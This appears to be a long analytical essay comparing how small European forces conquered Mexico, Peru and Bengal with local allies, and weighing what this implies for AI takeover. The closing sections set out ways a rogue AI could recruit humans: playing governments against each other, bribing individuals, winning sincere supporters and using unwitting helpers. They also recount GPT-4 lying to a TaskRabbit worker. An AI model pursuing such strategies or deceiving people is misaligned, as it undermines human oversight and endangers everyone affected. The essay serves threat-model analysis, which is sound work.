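The Aztec Empire was an alliance of three cities, Tenochtitlan, Tetzcoco and Tlacopan, that collected tribute from much of central Mexico. Tenochtitlan, on an island in a lake, was the strongest. East of it lay Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Aztecs had blockaded but never conquered, though Kokotajlo's summary describes it as a city that was thinking about rebelling. Indigenous Mexico's *Indigenous Tlaxcala* puts its population at about 150,000, in some 200 settlements under four rulers. Tlaxcala and the Aztecs had been at war for decades when Cortés arrived.

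The Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards in September 1519 before becoming their allies. According to *Native conquistadors* (Carballo, 2021), they then provided tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food, a place of refuge, and knowledge of the country and of local ways of fighting. Mexico News Daily describes a treaty under which Tlaxcala would accept the Spanish king and Catholicism, and in return would keep a separate identity and enjoy privileges that other Indigenous peoples lacked.

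Cortés entered Tenochtitlan that November with several thousand Tlaxcalans. By his own account, he took the ruler, Moctezuma, hostage and governed through him for months. He may have exaggerated. *The Native Conquistador* (Brian, Benton and García Loaeza, 2015) points out that he wrote his letters to the king to justify an expedition that was insubordinate and perhaps treasonous. While he was away fighting the force that had come to arrest him, the men he had left behind massacred nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. In late June 1520 the Spaniards fled at night with heavy losses. The historian Andrea Martínez Baracs credits the Spaniards' Indigenous allies with saving them (Briefly, *Indigenous allies saved the Spanish on the Night of Sorrows*).

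The survivors retreated to Tlaxcala without knowing how its people would receive them. Spanish chroniclers report that Tenochtitlan sent envoys offering peace and an alliance against the foreigners, and that some Tlaxcalan leaders wanted to accept. Tlaxcala was then the pivotal player, because it could have killed what remained of the expedition and Cortés could not have stopped it. It chose to keep its alliance with the Spanish.

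Cortés then gained supporters inside the empire. The royal family of Tetzcoco, one of the three ruling cities, was divided. Its ruler, Coanacoch, fled to Tenochtitlan as the Spaniards approached, while several of his brothers and half-brothers joined them. Cortés made one of the half-brothers, Tecocoltzin, ruler in his place, and Tecocoltzin urged the surrounding towns to join the Spaniards too. Brian and colleagues think that such a small group of Europeans could hardly have subdued the region if its peoples had united against them.

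According to Kokotajlo, Cortés began the final assault on Tenochtitlan in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The Spaniards were only about 1% of the army. They had 16 cannons and had built 13 ships to control the lake. The city surrendered in August.

A party that supplies 1% of an army can still decide a war, just as a player with 2 votes out of 100 can decide an election between two players with 49 each. The Aztecs had failed for decades to conquer Tlaxcala, and Tlaxcala had failed to break the Aztec blockade, so even a small Spanish force with unfamiliar weapons might have decided the war.

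### Peru: a war between brothers

The Inca empire was larger than the Aztec one, and it had just been through a civil war between two brothers, Atahualpa and Huascar. Atahualpa had won shortly before Pizarro reached him in November 1532. Pizarro said he came in peace, invited Atahualpa to a meeting in the town of Cajamarca, killed his attendants and took him prisoner.

No large ally took part in this attack. It worked because Atahualpa had let the Spaniards through his defences and came to meet them with an unarmed retinue, and because his armies held back while he was captive. Kokotajlo counted these as serious mistakes that someone familiar with events in Mexico would have avoided. The Incas knew nothing of those events, but Pizarro had spoken to Cortés before setting out.

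The Inca civil war gave Pizarro the allies he needed to conquer the empire after he captured Atahualpa. While captive, Atahualpa ordered the death of his brother and rival, Huascar, and Pizarro had Atahualpa killed in 1533. People in and around the capital, Cusco, had mostly supported Huascar, and many saw the Spaniards as help against Atahualpa's generals, whose army was occupying the city. Pizarro entered Cusco with their support and crowned Manco, another brother, as a puppet ruler.

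Manco soon found that his position gave him little power. He escaped in 1536, raised a huge army and besieged Cusco for most of a year. Fewer than 200 Spaniards held the city alongside Cañari and Chachapoya warriors, whose peoples the Incas had conquered within living memory or shortly before, and some Inca nobles who opposed Manco. The exact number of allies is unknown. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, notes that Spanish writers tended to ignore or undercount Indigenous people. Thousands of Cañari warriors also marched north with another conquistador, Sebastián de Belalcázar.

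Manco destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not take Cusco. His half-brother Paullu sided with the Spaniards, who crowned him in Manco's place. Manco withdrew to Vilcabamba, in the forested mountains, where his successors held out until 1572. By then the Spaniards had fought civil wars among themselves, with Andean soldiers on each side.

### What the allies expected, and what they got

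The model of alliances that can't rely on promises suggests why Tlaxcala might have felt safe. If Tenochtitlan had a strength of 10, Tlaxcala 8 and the Spaniards 3, Tlaxcala and the Spaniards could win together, but Tlaxcala could then remove its partner. The Spaniards should therefore have been the ones who were afraid. These numbers are only illustrative, but Tlaxcala's leaders would have had to be unusually farsighted to worry that the smallest party would end up ruling them.

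The model assumes fixed strengths, but in Mexico they changed. Ships brought more Spaniards every year, while repeated epidemics killed well over half of the Indigenous population within a century. Once a party of strength 3 outgrows its shrinking ally of strength 8, it no longer needs the alliance. Rhodes and Pergamon had made a similar mistake when they called in Rome against Macedon.

Another reason, according to Carballo, is that the two sides meant different things by an alliance. A dominant city in Mesoamerica (the region covering central Mexico and northern Central America) taxed its subjects but seldom tried to control their politics, religion or economy. The Tlaxcalans would have expected, at worst, another overlord of that kind, but Spain was beginning to build an empire that controlled people directly.

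The rewards varied a great deal:

| Ally | What it received | What it lost |
|---|---|---|
| Tlaxcala | Partial self-government as a recognised "Indian Republic" for the rest of the sixteenth century | Independence, and its freedom of religion |
| Huexotzinco, a neighbouring city-state | Less, by its own account, than Tlaxcala | By 1560 it was asking the king to lower its taxes |
| Rulers of Tetzcoco | The Spaniards' chosen candidate became ruler | Cortés hanged the deposed ruler, Coanacoch, on a journey to Honduras |
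| Nahua, Zapotec and Mixtec fighters in Guatemala | Land to settle, and a claim to privileges | The survivors had to petition to escape tribute |
| Manco Inca | A crown | Control of his own empire, and then his capital |

Kokotajlo wrote that the Spaniards betrayed their allies and broke their treaties. That fairly describes the outcome, but Tlaxcala's losses came slowly, and its people spent decades bargaining over them. According to the University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico*, they sent the Crown a series of paintings of their part in the conquest, the Lienzo de Tlaxcala, with a request for exemption from tribute. Another Tlaxcalan history shows the first meeting with Cortés as an occasion for gifts of turkeys. The Tlaxcalans had a claim to make and left out the fighting, but a map by the Otomi, who lived on Tlaxcala's northern frontier, shows Spanish horsemen beheading people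 there.

Elsewhere the gains from helping the Spaniards ended sooner. One Tlaxcalan community in Oaxaca won privileges by helping them but eventually lost those privileges, according to Gallup-Diaz (2010), in *Review of Indian Conquistadors*. The Kaqchikel, a Maya people, helped the Spaniards defeat their K'iche' rivals in Guatemala and later rose against the Spaniards twice. In the Andes, the viceroy Francisco de Toledo moved whole communities to new settlements in the 1570s, including people who had never fought Spain.

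### Smallpox and the caveat

Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI, objected that Kokotajlo had left out the main cause, which was disease. He read historians such as Alfred Crosby as showing that diseases from Europe and Africa destroyed American societies, and that technology and strategy mattered relatively little.

Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Afonso, and that even a 90% loss of population would not be enough to support the opposing view. Five hundred men facing 500,000 people instead of 5 million would still be outnumbered a thousand to one. Barnett answered that a society which loses nine tenths of its people loses more than nine tenths of its strength, because nobody is left to give or carry out orders. Kokotajlo then limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew this caveat after reading three long histories.

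He described one of them, a nineteenth-century work by William Prescott, in *predictions questions about conquistadors*. He wrote down his predictions before reading it, though several were too vague to score. He concluded that Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease, and possibly more than 50%.

The order of events in Mexico partly supports him. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in the autumn of 1520, a year after the alliance with Tlaxcala, so it can't explain why Tlaxcala joined. It killed Tlaxcalan leaders too. But the Spaniards had lost the city just before the disease arrived, despite their steel, horses and Tlaxcalan allies. By the time they won, smallpox had killed Moctezuma's successor and a large part of the population. Kokotajlo answers that Cortés had controlled the empire until his own men provoked the uprising, but this relies on Cortés's own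 account of his first months there.

The caveat is harder to drop for Peru. Many historians think an epidemic killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir in the 1520s, years before Pizarro's attack, and that their deaths started the war between Atahualpa and Huascar. Kokotajlo concluded that Pizarro would have done just as well against a naturally smaller population with the same civil war. That may be true, but the civil war is the disruption his caveat described. His better argument is that such disruption is common. Wars, revolts and disputed successions have given outsiders local allies in many places that had no epidemic, so the caveat remains but doesn't exclude many periods of history.

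### Steel, horses and ships

Kokotajlo ranked horses first, followed by steel armour, steel weapons, guns and ships, but then wondered whether ships belonged higher, because the small fleet on the lake may have been necessary to take Tenochtitlan. Handheld guns mattered little, and cannons were mostly useful for knocking down fortifications.

He thought the armour was easy to overrate, since many Spaniards swapped it for Aztec quilted cloth, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He believed the Aztecs' best chance of saving themselves was to learn to hold off cavalry with pikes, which they never quite managed. The Incas had more time to adapt, and they captured horses and made Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder.

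The historian Matthew Restall accepts that weapons mattered but rejects them as a complete explanation. According to SuperSummary's study guide to his book, he regards that explanation as a modern form of the old belief in European superiority. The final siege partly supports him, since about 99% of the attackers were local warriors, few of whom can have had steel weapons or horses. But Tlaxcala had fought the Aztecs for decades without winning until the Spaniards came, so steel, horses and ships must have added something that numbers alone had not.

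### Whose war was it?

According to Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Indigenous people saw the conquest as a civil war of their own, in which the Spaniards had an important but secondary part. The essays in *Indian Conquistadors* (edited by Laura Matthew and Michel Oudijk, 2007) extend this view to later campaigns. In Guatemala and northern Mexico, thousands of Indigenous people marched with the Spaniards, usually along established trade and conquest routes. Some were forced labourers, but others followed their own leaders as warriors and settlers. Matthew's *Memories of Conquest* (2012) traces one such group and its descendants in Ciudad Vieja, Guatemala, through the colonial period. Their paintings show the campaigns much as earlier paintings had shown pre-Spanish conquests, with the painters' own people as victors.

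Historians who take this view also object to the phrase "native allies". Restall now regards it as too centred on the Spaniards, because local leaders often made the alliance. Stefan Rinke, whose history of the fall of Tenochtitlan Dyck reviews, likewise writes that Tlaxcala and others joined because the Spaniards were useful to them. He adds that life improved for some of them, at least for a while.

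The reviewer in Times Higher Education (*Heroics of social climbing cowboys*) thought Restall sometimes attacked straw men. Alliance and manipulation are also compatible. Martínez Baracs describes Tlaxcala's relationship with Spain as both an alliance and a subordination.

Still, this work weakens Kokotajlo's explanation more than his conclusion. When he researched the subject further, he began with Prescott, whose portrait of resourceful Europeans these historians are trying to replace. If Tlaxcala had its own reasons to recruit Cortés, his diplomacy needn't have been brilliant. Kokotajlo had anticipated this, and argued that his conclusion would be even stronger if the conquistadors had no special cunning, because an AI wouldn't need any either. He is right about winning allies. But a party that owes its first victory to other people's quarrels must still gain power over its allies afterwards,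 and the Spaniards did so with the help of reinforcements and epidemics that their allies could not have foreseen.

A commenter on Kokotajlo's reading notes disputed that this was conquest at all. Cortés and Pizarro had toppled two recent and unpopular empires, but Spain took much longer to control most of the people in them. The Spaniards did worse against the Maya, whom the commenter thought more resilient because they were already fragmented and had no single ruler to seize. Kokotajlo answered that the important date is when the invaders can no longer be expelled, even if the worst consequences take a century to arrive. His definition seems better for a comparison with AI, but the Maya are a reminder that division can also protect people from an attacker who relies on capturing the central government.

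### How much credit for each cause

Restall's own explanation combines several causes, which the news site ICT lists as disease, political rivalries and Spanish steel. If an expedition needed all three to succeed, it makes little sense to ask which was the main cause. The Shapley value, which measures how much each member adds to a coalition on average, offers one way to divide the credit.

Suppose that Cortés was certain to win with all three, that he had no chance without local allies or without his weapons, horses and ships, and that his chance without smallpox was d. Smallpox then gets a share of (1 − d)/3, and each of the other two gets (2 + d)/6. Kokotajlo's estimates for d give:

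| Cause | If d is 10% | If d is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 30% | 17% |
| Local allies | 35% | 42% |
| Weapons, horses and ships | 35% | 42% |

So even on the low estimate, smallpox accounts for less than a third, and no single cause for a majority. These figures are only as reliable as the guesses behind them, and Cortés was never certain to win. Treating the causes as separate also understates how much they depended on one another. Tlaxcala would hardly have wanted an alliance with 500 men who couldn't fight, and fewer towns might have changed sides if disease had not been killing their rulers.

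## How did small European forces gain power in India, and where did such ventures fail?

Disease did not give Europeans the advantage around the Indian Ocean that it gave them in Mexico, because people there had lived with smallpox for many centuries. European gains in the region are therefore a cleaner test of how far a small force can get with ships, weapons and local partners.

### Ports without an interior

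Afonso de Albuquerque, Kokotajlo's third case, governed Portugal's possessions in Asia from 1509 until he died in 1515. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his opponents had more cannons. He wanted only a few ports from which to control the sea trade.

In 1510 a Hindu sea captain named Timoji urged the Portuguese governor, Afonso de Albuquerque, to attack Goa, on the west coast of India, and brought ships and men. Albuquerque took the city from the sultanate of Bijapur, lost it to the sultan's army within three months and recaptured it that November with fewer than 2,000 men. The next year he took Malacca, on the strait that leads to China, with about 1,200 men. Chinese merchants in the harbour lent him boats.

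Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513, which overstates his success. Albuquerque failed to take Calicut in 1510 and Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513, and he secured Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, only in 1515. Pepper kept reaching Europe through the Red Sea, and that trade had largely recovered by the middle of the century. Persia took Hormuz in 1622 with the help of English ships.

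Ships could supply a fort on the coast for years, but they could do little for an army inland. According to Bethencourt and Curto's *Portuguese Oceanic Expansion, 1400-1800*, disease and local resistance defeated a Portuguese attempt to occupy the interior of Mozambique in the 1570s. The Portuguese kept a network of forts there and tried instead to work their way into a confederation of chiefdoms. In 1594 they marched on the kingdom of Kandy, in the hills of what is now Sri Lanka, with thousands of local soldiers. When they killed the local soldiers' commander, whom they suspected of treachery, most of his men deserted, and Kandy's army destroyed the rest of the force.

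### Plassey and the sale of a throne

The English East India Company was a merchant company with a royal monopoly on English trade with Asia. In 1686 it went to war with the Mughal Empire, which then ruled most of India. The Company had a few thousand men and no important ally inside the empire. A Mughal admiral besieged its fort at Bombay for more than a year, and in 1690 the Company begged for pardon and paid a fine. Emperor Aurangzeb let it resume trading, probably because its trade earned him customs duties and its warships could harass his subjects at sea.

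In 1757 a Company army of about the same size won control of Bengal, one of the richest provinces in India. Its opponents had changed far more than it had. Aurangzeb had died in 1707, and provincial governors had begun to rule as kings, serving the emperor only in name. Commanders elsewhere had founded their own states. *Rethinking the Origins of British India* (Roy, 2010) describes how the richer and militarily weaker states paid tribute to one strong power for protection against a worse one. The main protectors were the Afghans and the Marathas, an alliance of warrior families from western India. The Company later became a protector too.

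Siraj ud-Daulah became nawab, or ruler, of Bengal in 1756 and captured Calcutta, the Company's base there. Robert Clive recaptured it for the Company the following January, and the two sides made peace. But several powerful people at the nawab's court wanted to remove him. Mir Jafar, one of his senior generals, wanted the throne. The Jagat Seths, a family of bankers who lent to the government, had quarrelled with the nawab over money. A merchant named Omichund carried messages between the plotters and the Company, then threatened to reveal the plot unless he received 5% of the nawab's treasure. Clive showed Omichund a forged treaty that promised him a share, and Omichund got nothing.

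The armies met at Plassey on 23 June 1757. Clive had about 3,100 men, about 2,100 of them Indian soldiers known as sepoys, and the nawab had about 50,000. But Mir Jafar and two fellow conspirators commanded most of the nawab's army and kept it out of the fighting. If about 12,000 of the nawab's men fought, Clive was outnumbered about 4 to 1 rather than 16 to 1. The Indian historian K. M. Panikkar, whom Roy quotes, called Plassey "a transaction, not a battle". After a cannonball killed Mir Madan, the loyal chief of artillery, Mir Jafar advised the nawab to withdraw for the day, and Clive attacked. Fewer than 30 of Clive's men died.

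Mir Jafar had much the same reason to hold back as the weakest shooter in the truel. By standing still, he risked little and could claim a reward from whichever side won. Clive marched to Plassey without knowing whether Mir Jafar would keep his promise.

Mir Jafar became nawab and promised the Company 10 million rupees and large gifts to its officers. When he fell behind with the payments, the Company replaced him in 1760 with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who gave it the revenue of three districts. Mir Qasim then rebuilt the army and tried to regain control of his finances, so in 1763 the Company fought him and restored Mir Jafar. The Company could make either man nawab, much as a party with 2 votes can choose the winner between two parties with 49 each, and it sold the throne three times in six years.

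Mir Qasim fled west to Awadh, whose ruler, Shuja-ud-Daula, had the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II, with him. In October 1764 they met the Company at Buxar with perhaps 40,000 men against its 7,000, most of whom were Indian. The Company won a hard fight, with more than 800 of its men killed or wounded. The alliance against it was weak. Shuja-ud-Daula had seized Mir Qasim's treasure before the battle, and the emperor's men did little fighting. Shah Alam soon went over to the British.

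In August 1765 Shah Alam gave the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal and its neighbouring provinces, in return for a yearly payment. In a thesis, Bérubé (2020) notes that this also gave the Company the military and judicial burdens of an empire, with revolts inside its territory and dangerous neighbours outside it. But Bengal's taxes could now pay for the Company's army. A few years later, when Shah Alam moved to Delhi under Maratha protection, the Company stopped paying him.

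### Why Indians preferred the Company

In a later book, quoted in the Indian magazine Open, Roy wrote, "The Company came to rule India because many Indians wanted it to rule India." Merchants who feared Maratha raids and the wars between the new states moved their money to the Company's ports at Calcutta, Bombay and Madras. Bankers in Benares declared their support for the Company several times because they feared the collapse of government more than British rule.

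But in his 2010 paper, Roy doubts that the bankers decided the outcome. Indian rulers borrowed just as heavily, and the Company raised 90% of its war finance in India, in the same market. Bankers lend to governments that look likely to survive, so their support may have been more a result of the Company's success than a cause of it. That seems right for the later wars, but in 1757 the Company had little success to show, and the Jagat Seths backed it because of their quarrel with the nawab.

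Soldiers sided with the Company because it paid them more reliably than its rivals did. Haidar Ali, who ruled Mysore in southern India, paid his cavalry for fewer days when money was short and expected them to make up the difference by plunder. By the early nineteenth century, the Company's Madras army gave a half-pay pension after 22 years, and its Bengal army settled retired soldiers on land. Roy found no record of a pension plan in any Indian army. The Bengal army also recruited high-caste peasants and respected their caste in barracks, so they felt they had higher standing in the army than outside it.

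The Company tried to keep its soldiers loyal to it alone. When an allied ruler in the south paid for some of the sepoys, the directors asked their officers to hide this from the men. They had a British official pay each soldier directly and gave the men British colours to carry. Most other rulers got many of their troops through commanders who paid and led their own men and might take them home when a battle went badly.

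Landowners got a bargain too, though a harsher one. From 1793 the Company recognised landlords' property in Bengal and protected it in its courts, but sold the estates of those who didn't pay the land tax. Bankers and officials bought many of these estates, and landlords with armed followers, who had resisted earlier governments, soon disappeared from the province. Bengal's revenue rose from about £2 million a year under the last nawabs to more than £5 million 25 years after the Company took over. Roy attributes the whole increase to taking more from landlords, since the land didn't produce more.

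These gains fed on themselves:

| | Mid-1760s | 1800 | 1818 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's revenue in India | £3 million | £8 million | £13 million |
| Revenue of the Peshwa, chief minister of the Marathas | £4 million | £4 million | £1.6 million |

Clive had about 3,000 men at Plassey, and by 1808 the Company had a standing army of 153,000. Roy argues that only the Company raised its income while it went on fighting. His figures for Indian states are rough because few of their accounts survive, but the direction is clear. Others paid for war by giving commanders the right to collect taxes, which left less for the next war. The Company was also lucky to hold the plains of Bengal, which yielded far more tax per square mile than the dry interior where the Marathas and Mysore were based. But land alone can't explain the Company's dominance, because earlier rulers of Bengal never dominated India.

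Several people who had helped the Company in Bengal did badly. Mir Qasim had the two heads of the Jagat Seth family killed in 1763 for supporting his enemies, and the family's business declined after the Company moved the treasury to Calcutta. The Company twice put Mir Jafar on the throne, and he died in 1765 heavily in debt to it.

### Rivals who could not hold together

In 1780 Mysore, the Marathas and the Nizam of Hyderabad agreed to attack the Company, the strongest power in India, and Haidar Ali of Mysore defeated it repeatedly that year. In a memo to his son Tipu, quoted in *The Tiger Aids the Eaglet* (Journal of the American Revolution, 2016), Haidar wrote that the English were all-powerful in India and advised Tipu to "put the nations of Europe one against the other". France, already fighting Britain in the American war, sent a fleet to help Haidar. According to the historian Edward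 Thompson, Haidar and Tipu came closer to ruining the Company than any other Indian enemy.

The East India Company escaped a coalition of the Nizam, the Marathas and Mysore by making separate deals. Warren Hastings, its governor-general, returned a district that the Nizam wanted, paid one Maratha ruler to keep his army out of Bengal, and made peace with the rest of the Marathas in 1782. Mysore fought on with French help until 1784 and gained nothing.

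The French commander in India, the Marquis de Bussy, still hoped to unite Mysore, the Nizam and the Marathas against the English. According to Gandhi's *Modern South India*, they had little interest. The Nizam had urged the Mughal emperor not to recognise Tipu as ruler of Mysore, and he and the Marathas then made an alliance against Tipu. When Tipu attacked Travancore, a small coastal state, in December 1789, the Company only had to join them. According to EBSCO's *Mysore Wars*, Lord Cornwallis, the new governor-general, formed a triple alliance with the Nizam and the Marathas. By 1792 Tipu had lost half his lands.

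Historians usually call the Nizam and the Marathas short-sighted. The economists Oak and Swamy (2009), in *Commitment and Conquest*, think more needs explaining, since the Company's military strength could have provoked an alliance against it. They argue that this didn't happen because Indian rulers found the Company's promises more credible than one another's. In a 2010 version of the paper, they grant that military strength and the rulers' mutual distrust also mattered, and claim only that the Company could not have succeeded without this credibility, imperfect as it was.

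Oak and Swamy's later study of the negotiations before the 1790 war, *Myopia or strategic behavior?* (2012), traces this trust partly to Pitt's India Act, which the British Parliament passed in 1784 to restrict unprovoked wars by the Company. They conclude that the act changed how the Company behaved and so made its promises more believable, and that the Company's allies were sensibly pursuing their own interests. In the junta model, the 5 would have joined the 7 and brought down the 10 if an outside authority could have stopped the 7 from turning on it afterwards. Parliament seems to have been such an authority for the Company, and no Indian ruler had an equivalent.

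The promise lasted only as long as people in London and Calcutta chose to honour it. Richard Wellesley, who became governor-general in 1798, expanded the Company's territory much more aggressively than the act was meant to allow. The Nizam had to dismiss his French officers that year and accept troops under the Company's control. The Company killed Tipu and took over Mysore in 1799, and Thompson notes that this left it facing the Marathas. It defeated them in 1803 and finally in 1818. The Marathas had gained land from the 1790 alliance, but they lost heavily to their former ally 13 years later. Oak and Swamy show that the Marathas' choice was reasonable given what they knew, but not that it was safe.

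### Did better armies decide it?

The political scientist J. C. Sharman disputes the usual view that Europeans won because they fought better. *Myths of military revolution* argues that the methods that transformed war in Europe hardly featured in European expeditions overseas. It attributes expansion before the Industrial Revolution to the Europeans' ability to find local allies and, above all, to their deference to states too strong to attack. His book *Empires of the Weak* (2019) adds disease as a factor in the Americas. The Mughal war fits his explanation well, since the Company survived in India for decades afterwards by deferring to people who could have expelled it and paying them customs duties.

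According to StrategyPage's review, Sharman also points out that the Ottomans, Mughals and Chinese were building huge land empires in the same centuries. Some of them did it as the Spaniards had, with local help. The Manchus, who conquered China from 1644, made up perhaps 1% of the population they came to rule, and a Chinese general let them through the Great Wall. Small groups have therefore taken over large states without any European advantage.

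His explanation is weakest for India after about 1750. Gordon writes in *The limited adoption of European-style military forces* that European-style infantry and artillery had proved superior there in the wars between the British and the French, yet few Indian rulers had adopted them thirty years later. Those who did, including Tipu and the Maratha ruler Mahadaji Sindhia, relied on hired European officers. When the Company went to war with Sindhia's successor in 1803, it offered his officers money to leave, and many did. By then the Company also had far more money than any rival. Better armies explain part of its later success, but it needed Bengal's taxes to pay for an army that large, and it had gained those taxes through Mir Jafar and the Mughal emperor.

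### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo considered the objection that he had picked only the successes, but rejected it. He argued that three men from one small region had conquered three separate parts of the world within a few years. The Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and there was no other region like the Indian Ocean where the Portuguese could have failed. He had also predicted, before he had heard of Albuquerque, that he would find a third case.

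His answer leaves out most of the other expeditions. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force sent to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them survived to reach Mexico. Hernando de Soto, who had been with Pizarro in Peru, led about 600 men through what is now the southeastern United States from 1539. He died on the way, and the expedition lost about half its men and founded no colony. Cortés joined the Emperor Charles V's attack on Algiers in 1541, without a command, and storms wrecked the fleet. If experience of earlier conquests explained the Spaniards' success, as Kokotajlo suggested, de Soto should have done better than Pizarro.

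The Portuguese kept failing in Morocco, though it was close to home. In 1515 Moroccan forces killed thousands of them at Mamora. In 1578 King Sebastian landed with about 20,000 men to help a deposed sultan regain his throne. Clive also backed a local claimant, but Sebastian's had already lost his army and his capital. Sebastian died at Alcácer Quibir with much of his army, most of the survivors were captured, and two years later the king of Spain took over Portugal.

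In Chile, the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor Pedro de Valdivia in 1553. Their commander, Lautaro, had been Valdivia's servant and knew how Spanish cavalry fought. The Mapuche learned to use pikes against cavalry and then to ride horses themselves. After they killed another governor in 1598, the Spaniards abandoned their towns south of the Biobío river, and the Mapuche kept most of that land until Chile's army conquered it in the nineteenth century.

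The Dutch held part of Taiwan for 38 years with the help of local villages. In 1661 Zheng Chenggong, a Chinese commander loyal to the fallen Ming dynasty, arrived with about 25,000 men. Many of the villages changed sides within weeks. Zheng besieged the Dutch fort, and a deserter from its garrison showed him where it was weak. The Dutch surrendered in February 1662.

| Venture | Main local partners | Result |
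|---|---|---|
| Company against the Mughals, 1686–90 | None of importance | Paid a fine and went back to trading |
| Company in Bengal, 1757–65 | A general with most of the enemy's army, and the state's bankers | Control of the revenue after eight years |
| De Soto, 1539–43 | Short-lived deals with chiefs | Half the men dead, no colony |
| Portugal in Morocco, 1578 | A deposed sultan | King and army lost |
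| Spain against the Mapuche, from 1550 | Some Indigenous auxiliaries | A frontier that held for more than two centuries |
| Dutch in Taiwan, 1624–62 | Villages near their forts | Expelled |

The famous conquests are subject to selection bias, so they are compatible with very poor odds for any one attempt. If 60 small expeditions each had a 5% chance of a spectacular conquest, three would succeed on average, and there would be a 95% chance of at least one success. Kokotajlo concludes only that such conquests are "occasionally possible", which the failures don't contradict. The failures do weaken the case for reading the conquistadors as evidence that a small, clever party would probably win. Estimating a real success rate would require a list of every expedition, including those that left few records, and the cases in the table are too few and too hand-picked for that.

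Still, these cases suggest that success depended most on what the local partners controlled, since nearly every venture had partners of some kind. Mir Jafar commanded most of the army Clive faced, while the deposed sultan had little left to offer. It also seems to have helped if the enemy had a central ruler to capture. De Soto seized chiefs as Pizarro had seized Atahualpa, but each chief ruled only a small area, and the Mapuche had no single ruler to seize. Small European forces lost against strong, undivided states such as Aurangzeb's and Zheng's.

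The attackers could usually try again, too. The Company lost its war in 1690 but kept its trading posts and waited until the empire fell apart. It needed only one good opportunity, so the Mughals had to stay united to keep it out.

Conquest took much longer in India than in Mexico. The Company was 157 years old when it fought at Plassey. After Plassey, it took 8 years to get Bengal's revenue, 42 to defeat Mysore, 61 to defeat the Marathas and 92 to annex the Punjab, in 1849. Its opponents had decades to notice the danger, and Haidar Ali described it exactly. In 1857, after the sepoys' terms of service had worsened, most of the Bengal army rebelled. The British put down the revolt with other Indian troops, many of them from the Punjab, which the British had conquered with the Bengal army eight years before.

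## Why might people side with an AI against other people?

The Indian bankers, soldiers and rulers who helped the East India Company mostly had ordinary reasons. The Company paid on time, or it was fighting somebody they feared more. An AI looking for human help could appeal to the same motives, and its helpers would not have to prefer AIs to people.

### Why a capable agent with few resources would want allies

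Several people objected that the queen-odds chess experiment left the AI with a bad strategy. An agent that reasons better than its opponents but has far fewer resources shouldn't fight them all at once. A clever person in that position would make alliances, hide, mislead people and gather strength quietly, and a capable AI could do the same. On this view, a rogue AI would end up at war with the world's combined armies only if it blundered or people caught it early.

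The argument applies to a limited range of AIs. AISafety.info, a website that introduces AI safety to newcomers, suggests that a weak AI might just obey people, one about as powerful as humanity might make deals, and a much more capable one might try to seize control. The philosopher Simon Goldstein also limits his argument in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* to a middle range, because he thinks theories of bargaining don't apply to an AI vastly stronger than people, just as they don't apply to people who step on anthills. Human allies therefore matter most to an AI that is strong enough to have something to offer but too weak to do without them.

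Such an AI would also need people to own the computers it runs on and keep the electricity connected. According to AISafety.info, an AI could get access to a biology lab through people it had hired or persuaded, although robots might eventually do the same work.

### Five ways to get human help

The most familiar way for an AI to win human allies is to help one power against another. Suppose a government has a 20% chance of winning a war alone and a 60% chance with an AI's help, and that it considers betrayal by the AI after victory no worse than defeat. If b is the probability of betrayal, the government should accept the help when 0.6 × (1 − b) is more than 0.2, that is, when b is less than two-thirds. If it also believes that the AI will otherwise help the enemy and cut the government's chance of winning to 5%, it should accept even when b is 90%. The enemy can reason the same way, although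 both governments might be better off if neither accepted.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, an American AI gains resources and authority largely because its government fears falling behind China. The story shows how this motive could work but isn't evidence that governments would behave this way.

An AI could also act as a kingmaker between two nearly equal sides, which would take much less strength than winning by itself. It could wait until late in the contest and take the better offer, while an AI that had already joined one side would win or lose with that side. But this works only while the contest is close, and the two sides could make the AI's support worthless by agreeing that neither will deal with it.

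Individuals may be easier to recruit than governments. AISafety.info says paying people may be the simplest way to persuade them. It gives the example of Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, who made billions without having to prove they were human.

A single helper usually makes so little difference that a selfish person would ask for very little in return for helping. Suppose a technician believes that doing the AI a favour would raise its chance of taking over by one in ten million, and would pay $10 million to avoid a takeover. The favour costs the technician an expected $1, so a bribe of $100,000 looks like a very good deal. If eight billion people have the same amount at stake, the expected cost to all of them is $8 billion. Most people aren't that selfish, but an AI would need only a few people who are.

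Some people might help an AI because they sincerely believed in its cause. They might think that it had feelings and that its owners were mistreating it, and they might be right about the mistreatment. Others might think it would govern better than people do. Goldstein thinks the most likely outcome may be that governments allow AI systems to be enslaved, which would give those systems a strong reason to rebel. Many free people opposed human slavery, so an enslaved AI could expect some human supporters too. Sincere supporters would be hard to deter with warnings that the AI would betray them, because they wouldn't be helping it for a reward.

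Finally, people might help an AI without knowing it. Freelancers often do jobs for clients they never meet, and employees may follow instructions without knowing who wrote them. When researchers tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, it persuaded a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight. A researcher was operating the website for the model, so the test showed only that the model could think of the lie and that one worker would accept it. Unwitting helpers also do only what they would do for any paying stranger, and an odd request may make them ask questions.

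People who know that an AI wants their help against other people have several reasons to refuse. They may feel loyal to the people it would harm, or fear prison. If the AI won, their families might suffer along with everybody else. Even someone who cares about none of this has to consider whether the AI would keep its promises.

### A promise that a growing party cannot keep

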